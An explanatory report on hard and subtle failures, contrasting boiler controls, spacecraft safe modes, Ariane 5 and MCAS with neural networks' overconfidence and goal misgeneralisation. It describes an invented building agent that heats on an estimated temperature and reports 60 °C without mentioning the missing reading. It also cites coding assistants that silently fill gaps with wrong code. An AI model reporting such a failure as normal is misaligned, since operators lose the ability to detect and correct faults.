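# Hard and subtle failure in simple and sophisticated AI systems

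## What counts as a failure, and what makes one hard or subtle

A computer system fails when it does not deliver the service it should. In a hard failure, the system visibly stops providing the service. It may halt, go into standby, display an error message or refuse the request. In a subtle failure, the system keeps producing output or taking action, but the output or action is wrong and nothing signals the error. Engineers have worked on both kinds since the first electronic computers. It is commonly claimed, more so since the spread of language models, that simple systems fail hard and sophisticated ones fail subtly.

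Viessmann's *Technical Service Bulletin* gives a plain example from heating. When the water temperature sensor in one of the company's boilers fails, the burner locks out and the boiler control displays the fault code "F6". The house gets cold, someone looks up the code, and a technician replaces the sensor.

A building's owner might put an agent in charge of the boiler. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as databases, files and web services. One morning the water temperature is missing from the database, so the agent estimates 60 °C from yesterday's log and the burner's running time, and keeps heating on that basis. But the weather has turned colder, the water is at 45 °C, and the radiators are lukewarm. In its daily report, the agent gives the temperature as 60 °C and mentions no problem. This agent is invented, though researchers are already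 working on language models for the job. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of that work, lists trust among the obstacles, because operators need to understand, override and audit what an automatic controller decides.

### From fault to failure

The standard vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies systems people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people conflate in everyday speech. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, a wording that allows a repairman and a designer to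 attribute the same error to different causes.

In the boiler, the fault is a broken sensor. The error is the control's value for the water temperature, which no longer reflects the actual temperature. The heating service fails when the control detects the error and locks out the burner. The lockout leaves the house cold, but it prevents a worse failure in which the burner runs without a valid temperature reading. The agent's building has the same fault. The error there is the figure of 60 °C in the agent's working notes, and the failure begins when settings based on that figure send lukewarm water to the radiators. If the estimate had been close, the broken sensor would have caused no failure. Avoiding failures in this way is a good part of the reason to use an agent.

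The chain also repeats at each level of a larger system. When a component fails, its failure is a fault in whatever contains it. A failed sensor is a fault in the boiler, and a failed boiler is a fault in the building. So a failure can be hard at one boundary and subtle at the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this from a public collection of failed agent runs. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter killed the agent that coordinated the others. The harness, the ordinary program code that runs the agents' tool calls and passes back the results, then issued a final answer that no agent had produced, so the user got an answer despite the crash. (The collection holds no successful runs, so this is 45 percent of failures, not of all runs.) The harness, not the model, hid the crash. *Characterizing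 Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly finds that many faults in real agent systems "do not fail transparently", because weak error handling and limited logging obscure the cause.

### Four ways to sort failures

Avižienis and colleagues classify failures by domain, detectability, consistency and consequences.

A failure's domain is what is wrong with the service. In a content failure, such as the agent's 60 °C, the information is wrong. In a timing failure, it arrives too early or too late. When both content and timing are wrong, the service has either halted or become erratic. Users see no further activity from a halted service, such as the locked-out boiler. An erratic service might be a device that sends meaningless messages over a network at arbitrary times.

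A failure is detectable if the system signals it to its users. To signal failures, the system needs a mechanism that checks the service, and that mechanism can also fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure.

When a system has two or more users, a failure is consistent if they all perceive the same incorrect service and inconsistent, or "Byzantine", if they perceive different things. The failure in the agent's building is inconsistent because the tenants feel the radiators while the manager reads the report.

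The consequences of a failure range from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude larger.

In a hard failure, the system halts and signals the fault, while in a subtle failure it produces wrong content, or sometimes acts at the wrong time, without a signal. Neither term describes how serious the consequences are, so a subtle failure is not necessarily worse. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, simulated 20 building zones for 30 days. A simple controller boosted the ventilation whenever measured carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. With ordinary sensor errors, it chose differently from a controller that knew the true value on 2.59 percent of steps, and with eight times the normal drift, on 7 percent. Air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. The simulation does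 not represent any real building, so the exact figures matter little, but they do show that a controller can keep making occasional wrong decisions without a signal and do almost no harm. A boiler that locks out during a hard frost can lead to a great deal of damage, even with a clear fault code on its display. For this reason, the 2004 vocabulary distinguishes a fail-stop system, which fails only by halting, from a fail-safe system, whose failures are all minor.

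Some of these terms have other meanings in related work. "Silent failure" in the 2004 paper means that no output arrives, whereas programmers now often use it for wrong output. A "hard fault" in the same paper is one that engineers can reproduce at will. Basarkar, Pang and colleagues (2011) note in *Modeling and Simulation of HVAC Faults in EnergyPlus* that some authors in building engineering call a fault hard when it is abrupt and soft when it develops over time. None of these terms means the same as "hard failure" in this report. For example, the agent's sensor broke abruptly, which is a hard fault in the building-engineering sense, but the failure that followed was subtle.

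### Did the service stop, and did anyone get a signal?

Whether something counts as a failure and what makes it hard or subtle are separate questions, and the answers can differ between sensors on a single inexpensive device. According to Watts' *Help Page for Boiler Control 294*, the control displays an error if it loses its boiler supply, outdoor or pressure sensor. Without the boiler supply sensor, it will not run the boilers. Without the outdoor sensor, it goes on heating at a fixed design temperature. Without the pressure sensor, it operates normally, except that it can no longer detect changes in pressure.

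The boiler sensor produces a hard failure. The other two produce what the 2004 paper calls a signalled degraded mode, which is neither hard nor subtle because the service continues and somebody knows that it is impaired. The agent's decision to carry on was defensible, but its report made the failure subtle. It could have produced a signalled degraded mode too, by heating on its estimate and putting the missing reading at the top of the report.

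A service can also stop without a signal. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, call one version of this a silent drop, in which an agent calls a tool and never gets back a result or an error. The agent then can't tell a dead tool from a slow one, at least until a time limit expires.

### Simple and sophisticated

Aviation regulators need a working definition of "simple" because simple devices require less paperwork for approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) counts a custom electronic device as simple only if deterministic tests and analyses can verify that it performs correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions. The criteria include the number of functions, interfaces, states, and transitions between states. Any other device is complex, even if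 it consists entirely of simple items.

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has a similar category, "low complexity". Analog Devices' *Unpacking IEC 61508* ties it to knowing all of an item's failure modes and how the item behaves in each. It also notes that its writer, an engineer, has never found a definition of low and high complexity that he agrees with.

Four features do most of the work in telling a boiler control from an agent:

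- Engineers can list the control's states and permitted outputs and check each one. Nobody can list the sentences or tool calls that a language model might produce.
- Programmers wrote the control's behaviour as rules. The model's behaviour came out of training on data.
- The control can fire the burner, stop it and display a message. The agent can do whatever its tools allow.
- When something blocks the agent's usual route, it can work out another one on the spot.

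The features usually occur together, but not always. A program that recognises handwritten digits has only ten possible outputs, but it learned how to choose among them. A large accounting package has more states than anyone could list, but people wrote all of its code. "Simple" and "sophisticated" are best treated as two ends of a range.

The last feature needs a qualification, because simple devices have alternative routes too, but ones that someone wrote down beforehand. According to *Basic Descriptions of Controller Operation*, part of a heating controller's manual, the device falls back on the room temperature if it loses its outdoor sensor. If it loses the room sensor as well, it holds the water at a constant temperature, 25 °C above the room setting for radiators and 10 °C above it for floor heating. If it has no reading from the stand-pipe, part of the boiler's pipework, it substitutes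 a value, as the agent did. That value is 120 °C, and room heating stops until someone switches the controller to manual mode. The designers picked a figure high enough to make the ordinary logic shut the heating down, whereas the agent looked for the most likely figure, which lets the heating continue.

### Exceptions in both directions

A thermostat is about as simple as a controller gets, and it can fail subtly for years. Suppose its sensor reads 2 °C too high and the owner sets it to 20 °C. The thermostat heats until the sensor reads 20 °C, at which point the room is at 18 °C, and holds it there. Basarkar and colleagues model the fault in just this way, as a shift in the setting:

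T(effective) = T(set) − ΔT

where ΔT is the sensor's reading minus the true temperature. The display shows 20 °C throughout. Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, explain why an ordinary alarm on the sensor does not help: the control loop itself drives the biased reading back to normal, so anyone who watches that sensor alone sees nothing amiss. The evidence moves elsewhere, for instance to a valve that stands further open than it should.

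Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on what automation leaves for human operators to do, that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes that would reveal it. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She was writing about industrial process control, decades before language models.

Real boilers also fail this way. In *How do outdoor reset sensors fail?*, a thread on a heating forum, an owner complains that his boiler is not giving enough heat. His outdoor sensor was reading about 10 °F too high, so the boiler ran as if the weather were milder than it was. This is only one man's account, but the Watts control, a similar device, reports an error when the wire to its outdoor sensor breaks. Whether the owner gets an error message or just too little heat therefore depends on the type of fault. Zhang, Leach and Bae (2021)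 divide sensor faults into bias, drift, loss of precision and complete failure. A check for a broken or shorted wire can catch complete failure but not drift, because a sensor that has drifted still sends a valid signal with the wrong reading.

Sophisticated systems fail hard as well. A model may decline a task and say so, which researchers call abstention, or the run may simply die. When Iannillo and colleagues injected faults into agents' tool calls, 4.4 percent of the runs with the smaller of two models never completed, and neither did 8.9 percent of the runs with the larger one. Those runs hit a time or step limit, or an error that nothing handled. (The gap between the two models is small enough to be chance.)

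| | Hard failure | Subtle failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple system** | A boiler control loses its water sensor, locks out the burner and displays a code | A thermostat with a drifted sensor holds the room at 18 °C and displays 20 °C |
| **Sophisticated system** | A model refuses a task and says so, or an agent's run crashes on an error from a tool | A building agent estimates a missing temperature, heats on the estimate and reports nothing unusual |

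Both simple and sophisticated AI systems can have either hard or subtle failures, but there is some evidence that simple systems tend to fail hard and sophisticated ones tend to fail subtly.

Iannillo and colleagues sorted failure reports from 1,774 public repositories of the tools that agents call, most of which are simple, conventional programs. Of 14,829 failures, 70 percent were explicit errors, and about 14 percent were results in the right form with the wrong content. This looks like good evidence that simple systems mostly fail hard, but it has a serious limitation, because people can only report failures they notice. The true share of subtle failures is probably higher, and we can't tell from these reports by how much.

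Among sophisticated systems, most of the agents' runs in the fault experiment did continue to an answer, and the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A finished run is not necessarily a subtle failure, however, since the agent may say in its answer that a tool was down. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, has made the claim about successive generations of a single technology. Twiss gave several versions of ChatGPT a bug they could not fix, because the program referred to a column of data that did not exist. According to hapticpaper's summary in *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), the older models tended to point out the missing column or add defensive checks, while Twiss complains that newer assistants write code that runs cleanly but is wrong. The test was small, but as in the heating example, an input was missing and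 the system could either report the gap or fill it.

None of this settles whether simplicity itself makes a system fail hard. The Viessmann boiler locks out because an engineer foresaw a bad sensor and built in a response. Without that response, the same simple control would have kept firing the burner based on a meaningless sensor reading.

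## How a simple system detects a fault and stops

The fault response in Viessmann's boiler control has the same parts as a spacecraft's. A check compares something in the system with what it should be, and a rule determines whether a failed check warrants action. If so, the system moves to a safe state, which it can enter and remain in without causing harm. It signals that it has stopped and stays in that state until something restarts it.

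### The checks

Most of the common checks are crude, and each has a blind spot:

- A range test compares a reading with fixed limits. Like the boiler control's check for a broken wire, it misses a reading that is wrong but plausible.
- A checksum is a short number computed from a block of data and sent along with it. The receiver repeats the computation, and a mismatch means that the data changed on the way. If the data was already wrong when the sender computed the checksum, the numbers match.
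- A comparison runs the same calculation on two channels and looks for a difference. NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of course slides, warns that this misses common-mode faults, which affect both channels alike.
- A watchdog timer counts down and resets the processor when it reaches zero. A working program keeps setting the timer back to its starting value, and a program stuck in a loop does not. A program that produces nonsense on schedule also keeps the timer from running out.
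- A heartbeat is a short message that one computer sends another at regular intervals. If the messages stop for longer than a set limit, the receiver treats the sender as failed, although the network may be at fault.

These checks all turn wrong output into missing output. The NASA guide *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) calls data "detectably incorrect" if its users can tell that they should not trust it. A flight computer can discard a packet with a bad checksum and proceed as if the packet had never arrived, and it is much easier to design for missing data than for wrong data.

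### Safe mode

Spacecraft are a good example of the rest of the sequence because nobody can reset them in person. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the design used at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). A monitor compares a measurement with a threshold. Many monitors respond only after several bad readings in a row, a rule called a persistence filter, so that a momentary glitch does not shut anything down.

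The Cassini spacecraft, which orbited Saturn, had a monitor that worked like a very slow watchdog. Its timer usually counted down from several days, and every command from Earth reset it. If the timer reached zero, the software responded as if the spacecraft could no longer receive commands. The spacecraft went into safe mode, waited 15 hours for the ground team to make contact, and then began swapping radio units and antennas, pausing for several hours after each group of swaps. It would have repeated this until a command arrived.

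In safe mode, a spacecraft switches off all nonessential systems, cancels the commands it was carrying out, turns to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe and changes to a low-gain antenna. *Initialization*, a page in NASA's software handbook, sets conditions for the resulting state. Temperature and orientation must be stable, and the spacecraft must generate more power than it uses. It must accept commands and transmit at least a bare carrier signal, at predictable times. It must also be able to remain in this state without help, typically for 14 days.

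People on the ground then diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal operation. The computer may have to restart itself first, and a restart that reloads a corrupted state will fail again. The handbook therefore requires the software to rely on less stored information after each failed attempt, until it reaches a minimal configuration that engineers have fully tested.

In January 2026, TESS, a NASA satellite that searches for planets around other stars, had a power fault while observing the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS. According to NASA's *TESS Status Updates* (2026), the satellite had turned to point at a target, but its solar panels had not rotated to stay facing the Sun. The batteries slowly drained, a check detected low power, and TESS entered safe mode on 15 January. It resumed observations on 18 January. NASA's *TESS special observation of interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS update*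 (2026) reports that about 2.8 days of observation were lost.

The fault was a mistaken command from the ground. Briefly's *NASA confirms TESS temporarily felled by command error*, summarising reporting by The Register, relays a NASA spokesperson's explanation that TESS had no onboard protection against that command but did have protections against draining its batteries. Morgan writes that designers usually do not have to protect a spacecraft against its operators' errors. The battery check still protected TESS from this one because it tests for battery drain, which many different faults can cause.

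A stop of this kind is easy to notice, even for people outside the control room. When a reaction wheel, one of the spinning wheels that orient a spacecraft, powered off on the SOLAR-1 satellite in July 2026, NOAA's *SOLAR-1 in Safe Hold* (2026) notified data users the same day and gave the cause. The system can also usually recover. JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025) counts four unexpected safe modes on the Jupiter orbiter Juno since 2016, and the spacecraft recovered fully from all of them. The two most recent happened on the same day, during a close pass of the planet, and kept the instruments from observing for the rest of that flyby.

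But safe mode can contain faults of its own. NASA's handbook cites the Lewis spacecraft, which NASA lost because its safe mode had a design flaw and the operators relied on that mode without adequate monitoring. The handbook also describes a near miss on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. After launch, engineers found that a solar flare could corrupt all the identical copies of its file system at once, and the orbiter might have needed those files to enter safe mode.

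### Fail-stop processors

TESS had been draining its batteries for some time before the check tripped. For a computer whose results go straight to other computers, such a delay may be too long, since the others will already have acted on wrong data. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), defined a stricter ideal, the fail-stop processor, by three properties:

- It halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
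- Any other processor can detect that it has halted.
- Part of its storage, called stable storage, survives the failure, and every other processor can read it.

When a processor has all three properties, another processor can detect that it has halted, read its last good state and take over its work. Real processors have none of these properties, so Schneider showed how to approximate them with several ordinary processors. His "k-fail-stop processor" behaves like a processor with all three unless more than *k* of its components fail.

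A system built to survive one failure (*k* = 1) has two processors that run the same program and three others that each keep a copy of the stable storage. Whenever the program has a result to record, the storage processors compare the requests from the two program processors. They record the result if the requests match. If the requests differ or one is missing, the storage processors record nothing, set a variable named "failed" to true and signal both program processors to halt. Other machines see the program's results only by reading the storage, so the wrong value never reaches them. They can also read "failed" there.

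A disagreement between two copies doesn't show which one is wrong, so the good processor halts along with the bad one. Schneider suggests running diagnostics on both afterwards and reusing whichever passes. The storage has to keep giving correct answers after a failure, so it needs three copies to leave a correct majority. In general, tolerating *k* failures takes *k* + 1 processors for the program and 2*k* + 1 for storage.

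This gets expensive. Suppose an application needs the computing power of *N* processors and must survive *k* failures. It then needs *N* + *k* fail-stop processors, and if each has its own hardware, the total is

(N + k) × (3k + 1)

which comes to 44 real processors for *N* = 10 and *k* = 1. Storage is light work, though, and several fail-stop processors can share the machines that do it. If three machines can handle the storage for all eleven, the total falls to 11 × 2 + 3 = 25. The main alternative is to run every program on three processors and take a majority vote, which uses 30 and hides the failure completely, with no halt at all. Schneider called his own design "perhaps too expensive for all but the most demanding applications".

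He also stressed that it could only be an approximation. Any real system has a finite number of parts, so enough failures can disable all of its checks. The design also assumes that processors fail independently. If both program processors run the same faulty code, they send the same wrong result, and the storage accepts it.

Unlike a fail-stop processor, one with a Byzantine fault keeps running and may do anything. It might send different values to two neighbours, so that they can no longer agree on what happened. *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) also describes the crash fault, in which the processor stops with no guarantee that others can easily tell. Some engineers call any arbitrary wrong output Byzantine, but Hodson and colleagues use the term only for inconsistent failures.

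Schneider's design fails by halting, even though its parts can have Byzantine faults, meaning that they can fail in any way. A faulty program processor could send different requests to different storage processors, so the storage processors first run an agreement protocol to make sure they are all comparing the same requests.

Spacecraft engineers use a smaller, related design called the self-checking pair, in which two units compare their outputs and the pair stops sending output if they differ. Hodson and colleagues report that engineers accept that true self-checking hardware very rarely produces undetected wrong output, around once in a trillion hours. But the pair stops more often than a single unit would, since a failure in either half stops both. If each half fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the pair stops about once in 5,000 hours.

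### Coverage and false alarms

Most equipment has cheaper checks than this, and they miss some faults. Detection coverage is the share of faults that a system's checks catch. Take 1,000 units that run for 10,000 hours each, with one fault per 10,000 hours of operation on average, and assume that someone repairs each stopped unit quickly:

expected faults = 1,000 × 10,000 × (1 / 10,000) = 1,000

With 99 percent coverage, about 990 of these faults end in a visible stop and about 10 go undetected. Anyone who reads the maintenance records will see 990 hard failures and conclude that this equipment fails hard. The 10 units with undetected faults may be producing wrong output, and they do not appear in the records until someone notices.

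The checks can also trip when nothing is wrong. If false alarms are as frequent as faults, the same fleet has about 1,000 needless stops, slightly more than half of the 1,990 total.

A designer can usually reduce false alarms only by accepting more missed faults, and vice versa. A longer persistence filter might halve the false alarms to 500 but lower the coverage to 98 percent, leaving 20 faults undetected instead of 10. According to Hodson and colleagues, a spacecraft's checks switch off working units until no spares remain if they are too sensitive, and let a malfunctioning unit keep running if they are not sensitive enough. The right balance depends on the consequences of stopping, which can itself do harm in some places, such as a busy road.

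Engineers can estimate coverage by introducing faults on purpose and counting how many the checks catch, but they can only introduce faults they have thought of. A figure like 99 percent may therefore leave out some kinds of fault that occur in the field. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 faults in the field are of a kind nobody thought of, and that the checks miss all of them. If the checks catch 99 percent of the other 950, about 60 faults go undetected instead of 10, and most of the remaining risk comes from the 50 that nobody thought of.

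### Ariane 5 flight 501

Stopping works only if the system has a safe state to stop in. Morgan notes that critical events, which a spacecraft has only one chance to complete, are an exception to the usual rules. During such an event, completing it takes priority over the spacecraft's safety. A rocket is in a similar position throughout its climb because it cannot go into standby in mid-air.

The first Ariane 5 flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the loss to a failed number conversion in the guidance software. The rocket had two guidance units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767.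 The software came from the older Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity was considerably lower at that stage of the flight. On Ariane 5 the number was too large, and the conversion raised an exception, the processor's signal that it cannot complete an operation.

The units then reported the failure on the data bus, saved the details to memory and shut down their processors, as their specification required for any exception. The standby unit stopped first. The active unit followed within the next 72-millisecond data cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was now sending data that included a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart. The guidance units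 had failed hard, but this led to a subtle failure in the main computer, which kept steering with wrong data for the roughly two seconds before the rocket broke up.

The calculation that overflowed was meant to align the guidance platform before lift-off and had no use in flight. It kept running after lift-off because of a countdown requirement that applied to Ariane 4 but not to Ariane 5. Engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had tested that reasoning against trajectory data.

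The inquiry's more general criticism was of the shutdown rule. The Ariane programme had designed its error handling for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to switch off the broken unit and use the other. But a design error is present in both units, so the rule switched off two units whose hardware was working. The inquiry suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists "no processor shutdown" among the corrections. For a rocket in flight, continuing with an estimate is better than shutting down, and it is also how the building agent handles its missing temperature.

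### MCAS and its single sensor

The Ariane software at least detected its error. If no check covers a bad input, a simple system acts on it as it would on a good one.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a function in the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When it is too high in certain kinds of manual flight, MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS relied on one at a time.

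Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (Albright, 2019). The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, found in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that erroneous data from a single sensor had activated MCAS. On the Lion Air aircraft, an earlier repair had left the sensor mis-calibrated, and nobody caught the mistake during the repair or the installation. The sensor's readings were therefore biased, like the drifted thermostat's.

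Each time the pilots countered MCAS with the electric trim switch, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the control surface pilots normally use for this.

In these accidents, the faulty sensor set off several effects in the cockpit, and the crews knew that something was badly wrong. They may have lacked a message that identified the cause. The aircraft had an alert for when its two sensors disagreed, and Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

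Boeing's correction adds the missing comparison, threshold, persistence filter and safe state. According to Aviation Today (2020), the new software compares the two sensors, and if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more for a set time, it disables the system that includes MCAS. This is a safe state because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The FAA also required limits on how often and how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, in case a bad reading gets through. The Lion Air crash had other causes besides the missing comparison. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors.

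### Silent data corruption

A comparison like Boeing's still depends on the processor subtracting correctly, which processors very occasionally fail to do. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without raising an exception, so the program continues with the wrong number. The usual causes are manufacturing defects and ageing, whose effects may appear only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads.

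The standard protection for computer memory is an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits with the data. The most common type can correct one flipped bit and detect two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that these codes don't protect against errors in the computation itself. If the processor gets a multiplication wrong, the code won't detect that the stored product is incorrect.

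Such errors are rare on any one chip, but training a large language model uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Altenbernd and colleagues cite figures from the developers' earlier reports. Silent corruption disrupted Google's training of its Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and Meta recorded six incidents in a 54-day run, or one every nine days. These counts can include only the corruption that somebody eventually traced.

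Altenbernd and colleagues studied the effects of undetected corruption by training small language models on a single processor and flipping chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. In a test on their smallest model, the outcome depended on which bit they flipped. Computers store these inputs in a form of scientific notation, with separate bits for the sign, digits and exponent. Flips in the highest exponent bits produced "not a number" values, which can spread through a model and cause a hard failure by abruptly stopping training. Flips in slightly lower exponent bits made the trained model measurably worse, while flips in the digits or sign had no noticeable effect.

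In a further test on the exponent and sign bits, however, every corrupted run ended with different parameters from the matching fault-free run, even when it performed just as well. The researchers injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, so the experiment is a stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in practice. But *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a study of defective machines from a real data centre, found the same pattern. The training loss, the error measure that engineers watch during training, stayed similar while the parameters drifted away from their correct values, so the loss cannot show whether the hardware is computing correctly. The resulting model is not necessarily worse, since many different sets of parameters can perform equally well.

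Running every calculation twice on different chips would catch most of these errors, but would take about twice the computation. Altenbernd and colleagues propose watching for suspicious jumps in certain internal values and repeating the last training step when one occurs. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, repeat only the part of the calculation where they found that errors do lasting damage, and add safeguards that need less computation elsewhere. This lengthens training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, mostly fade, while Xia and colleagues found one part of that pass where they persist. Both teams based their protection on the damage they saw when they injected faults themselves.

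### The designers' list

Gärtner writes that the first step in designing for faults is to specify which faults the system should tolerate. His example is a tiny program that switches a variable back and forth between 1 and 2. The designer expects one fault, which sets the variable to 0, and adds a rule that changes 0 back to 1. If some other fault sets the variable to 7, no rule applies. Gärtner calls such states "untolerated".

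NASA asks for this list of faults in writing. Hodson and colleagues call it the failure hypothesis and warn that a single failure outside it could bring down the entire system. So a simple system fails hard only when its designers listed the fault and chose a response that suits the situation. The Ariane engineers did not choose such a response. An entry such as "low battery" also covers causes that nobody foresaw, including a mistaken command from the ground. Simplicity helps mainly by keeping the list short enough to check.

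## Why a learned system gives an answer where a simple one would stop

Unlike the boiler control, a neural network has no list of faults with a response to each. Its developers feed it examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. This procedure doesn't create a safe state or a fault code. The network tends to answer even in situations its developers never considered, partly because its arithmetic produces some output for every input, and partly because training and grading usually reward answers.

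### No output for "error"

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. One that recognises handwritten digits takes in the brightness of each pixel, multiplies and adds its way through several layers, and ends with ten scores, one per digit. A function called softmax then converts the scores into confidences, which are all positive and add up to 100 percent:

confidence in class k = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

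With three classes and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the confidence in the first class is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or 79 percent.

A digit classifier processes a photograph of a shoe with the same arithmetic it uses for a handwritten 7. It has no output for "not a digit", so it returns confidences for the ten digits that add up to 100 percent. No number overflows, and no exception stops the program the way one stopped the guidance units on Ariane 5.

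A confidence threshold won't always make the program stop on an unfamiliar input. Suppose it reports an error whenever its highest confidence is below, say, 90 percent. It would stop at 79 percent. But if an unfamiliar input makes every score five times as large, giving 10, 0 and 0, the confidence rises to 22,026 / 22,028, or 99.99 percent, and the program gives an answer. The larger scores don't reflect any better evidence for the first class.

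Scores can grow like this far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves it for networks built from ReLUs, a common component that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. If all the numbers in an input are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the confidence in one class approaches 100 percent.

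More precisely, for almost every input *x* and any margin ε above zero, scaling *x* by some factor α makes the network's confidence in some class at least 1 − ε. This requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, and Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. A more restrictive requirement is that the inputs can grow without limit. Pixel brightness is bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. A network that reads raw sensor values comes closer to meeting this requirement, since a broken sensor may return an extremely large number.

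Where the theorem applies, no confidence threshold will catch these inputs. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, doesn't help either, because the gaps between the scores still grow without limit.

The fault comes from this type of network, not from learning itself. An older type, the radial basis function network, compares an input with stored training examples. Each example adds an amount to the class scores that shrinks toward zero as the input gets farther from that example. When an input is far from all the examples, every score is close to zero. With three classes, each then gets about 33 percent, so a confidence threshold would work.

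Hein and colleagues also improved ReLU networks by making half of each training batch noise images and training the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes for those images. The network then became less confident on noise and on real images from unrelated collections, while its error rate on the original task stayed about the same. Like TESS's battery check, training on noise covers many cases that nobody listed.

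### When the skill carries over and the aim does not

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use. In a system that takes actions, a shift can make the system act incompetently, or it can leave its skills intact but cause it to pursue the wrong goal.

The standard demonstration comes from a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

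The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The network still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "move right" had earned the same reward, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

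An observer would notice a character stuck in a pit, but a character that runs skilfully to the end of the level looks like a success unless the observer knows that the goal was to get the coin. The checks that protect a spacecraft would not detect this failure either, because the inputs are all within range, the program keeps resetting its watchdog timer, and a second copy of the same network would also run to the right.

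The network missed the coin somewhat less often than a player who could not see it would have. In other experiments in the paper, the training was also consistent with more than one goal, and nobody chose which one the network learned. One network learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Another was trained in mazes where keys were scarce and was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

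More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Both remedies depend on someone suspecting beforehand that the coin's position matters. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, reports a method that doesn't require this foresight. Its network kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, and went for the coin. But it needed time in the new levels, and a system has not had that time when it first meets a shift.

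### From avoided questions to wrong answers

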